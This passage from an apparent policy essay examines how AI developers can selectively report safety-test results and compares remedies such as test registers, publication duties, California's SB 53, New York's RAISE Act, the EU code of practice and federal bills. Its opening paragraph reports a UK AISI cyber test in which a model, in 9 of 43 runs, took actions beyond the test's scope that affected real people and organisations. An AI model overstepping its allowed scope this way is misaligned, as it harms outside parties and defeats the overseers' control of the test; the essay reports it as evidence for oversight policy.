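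A test run by a public body provides a more reliable count. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and published its findings on 4 August. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The institute also risked criticism, because it had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. The usual safeguards were off, so the 21 percent rate does not show how the model behaves for ordinary users. But the public knows the total number of runs and does not have to guess how many went unreported.

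### Which remedies reach this stage

Several remedies could restrain what a developer does with its results. Most are voluntary, limited or not yet in force:

| Remedy | In force in December 2026? | What it restrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public register of tests begun | No | Hiding whole tests |
| Duty to publish every result | No | Hiding tests or single results |
| Evaluators' right to publish | By contract, at some developers | Suppressing outsiders' conclusions |
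| Standards for reporting tests | Yes, but voluntary | Vague reporting, and some spin |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | Selective reporting to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Silence about a new model's risks, and false statements |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, due in January 2027 | Much the same, and slow reporting of incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed, but audits start in 2028 | A developer's sole control over its risk assessment |
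| Federal bills in Congress | No | Mainly the decision to release |

A register would be the most useful of these, because it would supply the missing count. Kalkar and colleagues report that California will have a register of AI auditors by 2029, but it will not list the tests they run. A register of tests would need a narrower scope than a register of clinical trials, because a developer may run automatic tests on every version of a model during training, and nobody could read a list of them all. The developer could instead register each test it might cite when deciding on a release, with the model version, the number of attempts and the starting date. The test questions could stay secret. A developer might still try a test informally and register it only if the result looked promising.

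A duty to publish every result would be harder to apply, since some results could help an attacker. Many clinical trials are subject to such a duty, but enforcement is weak. Kalkar and colleagues suggest different levels of access for AI evaluations. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full findings, as would a regulator or court when the developer had to correct a fault. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. The developer could respond to the findings, but any unresolved dispute would stay visible in the record. This would protect secrets better than full publication, but most readers would have to rely on the oversight body, which in most places does not exist yet.

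The right to publish would be stronger in law than in a contract, because a developer can change the terms when a contract expires. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. That pledge does not guarantee that the evaluators can publish. The most valuable clause in METR's recent agreement may be the one that lets METR disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions. Any developer could accept that clause without revealing trade secrets.

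Reporting standards deal with results that a developer publishes in too little detail. For example, the STREAM checklist, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A system card that followed it would include, among other details, how the testers drew out the model's abilities and what baseline they used, so readers could notice a low number of attempts or a weak comparison. But like CONSORT in medicine, such a checklist applies only to tests that someone has chosen to report.

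The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so a company cannot pick the most flattering examples. The public may see only a summary of the report, or sometimes nothing at all.

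California's SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, with the results, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with fines of up to $1 million. The developer can redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer still chooses what to emphasise in the summary, and "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably not count as misleading. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

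None of these laws takes the release decision away from the developer. Bills in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as they stood on 4 December, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's power over drugs.
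- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see results that a developer might prefer not to mention, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would, like the other two, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. An earlier FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have the largest developers assessed twice a year by licensed outside bodies, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

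A regulator's power to block AI releases would be only as useful as the evidence the regulator sees. The FDA can refuse a drug partly because it sees the failed trials as well as the successful ones. If a developer ran ten tests and submitted only the three with good results, an AI regulator could approve the model without knowing about the other seven.
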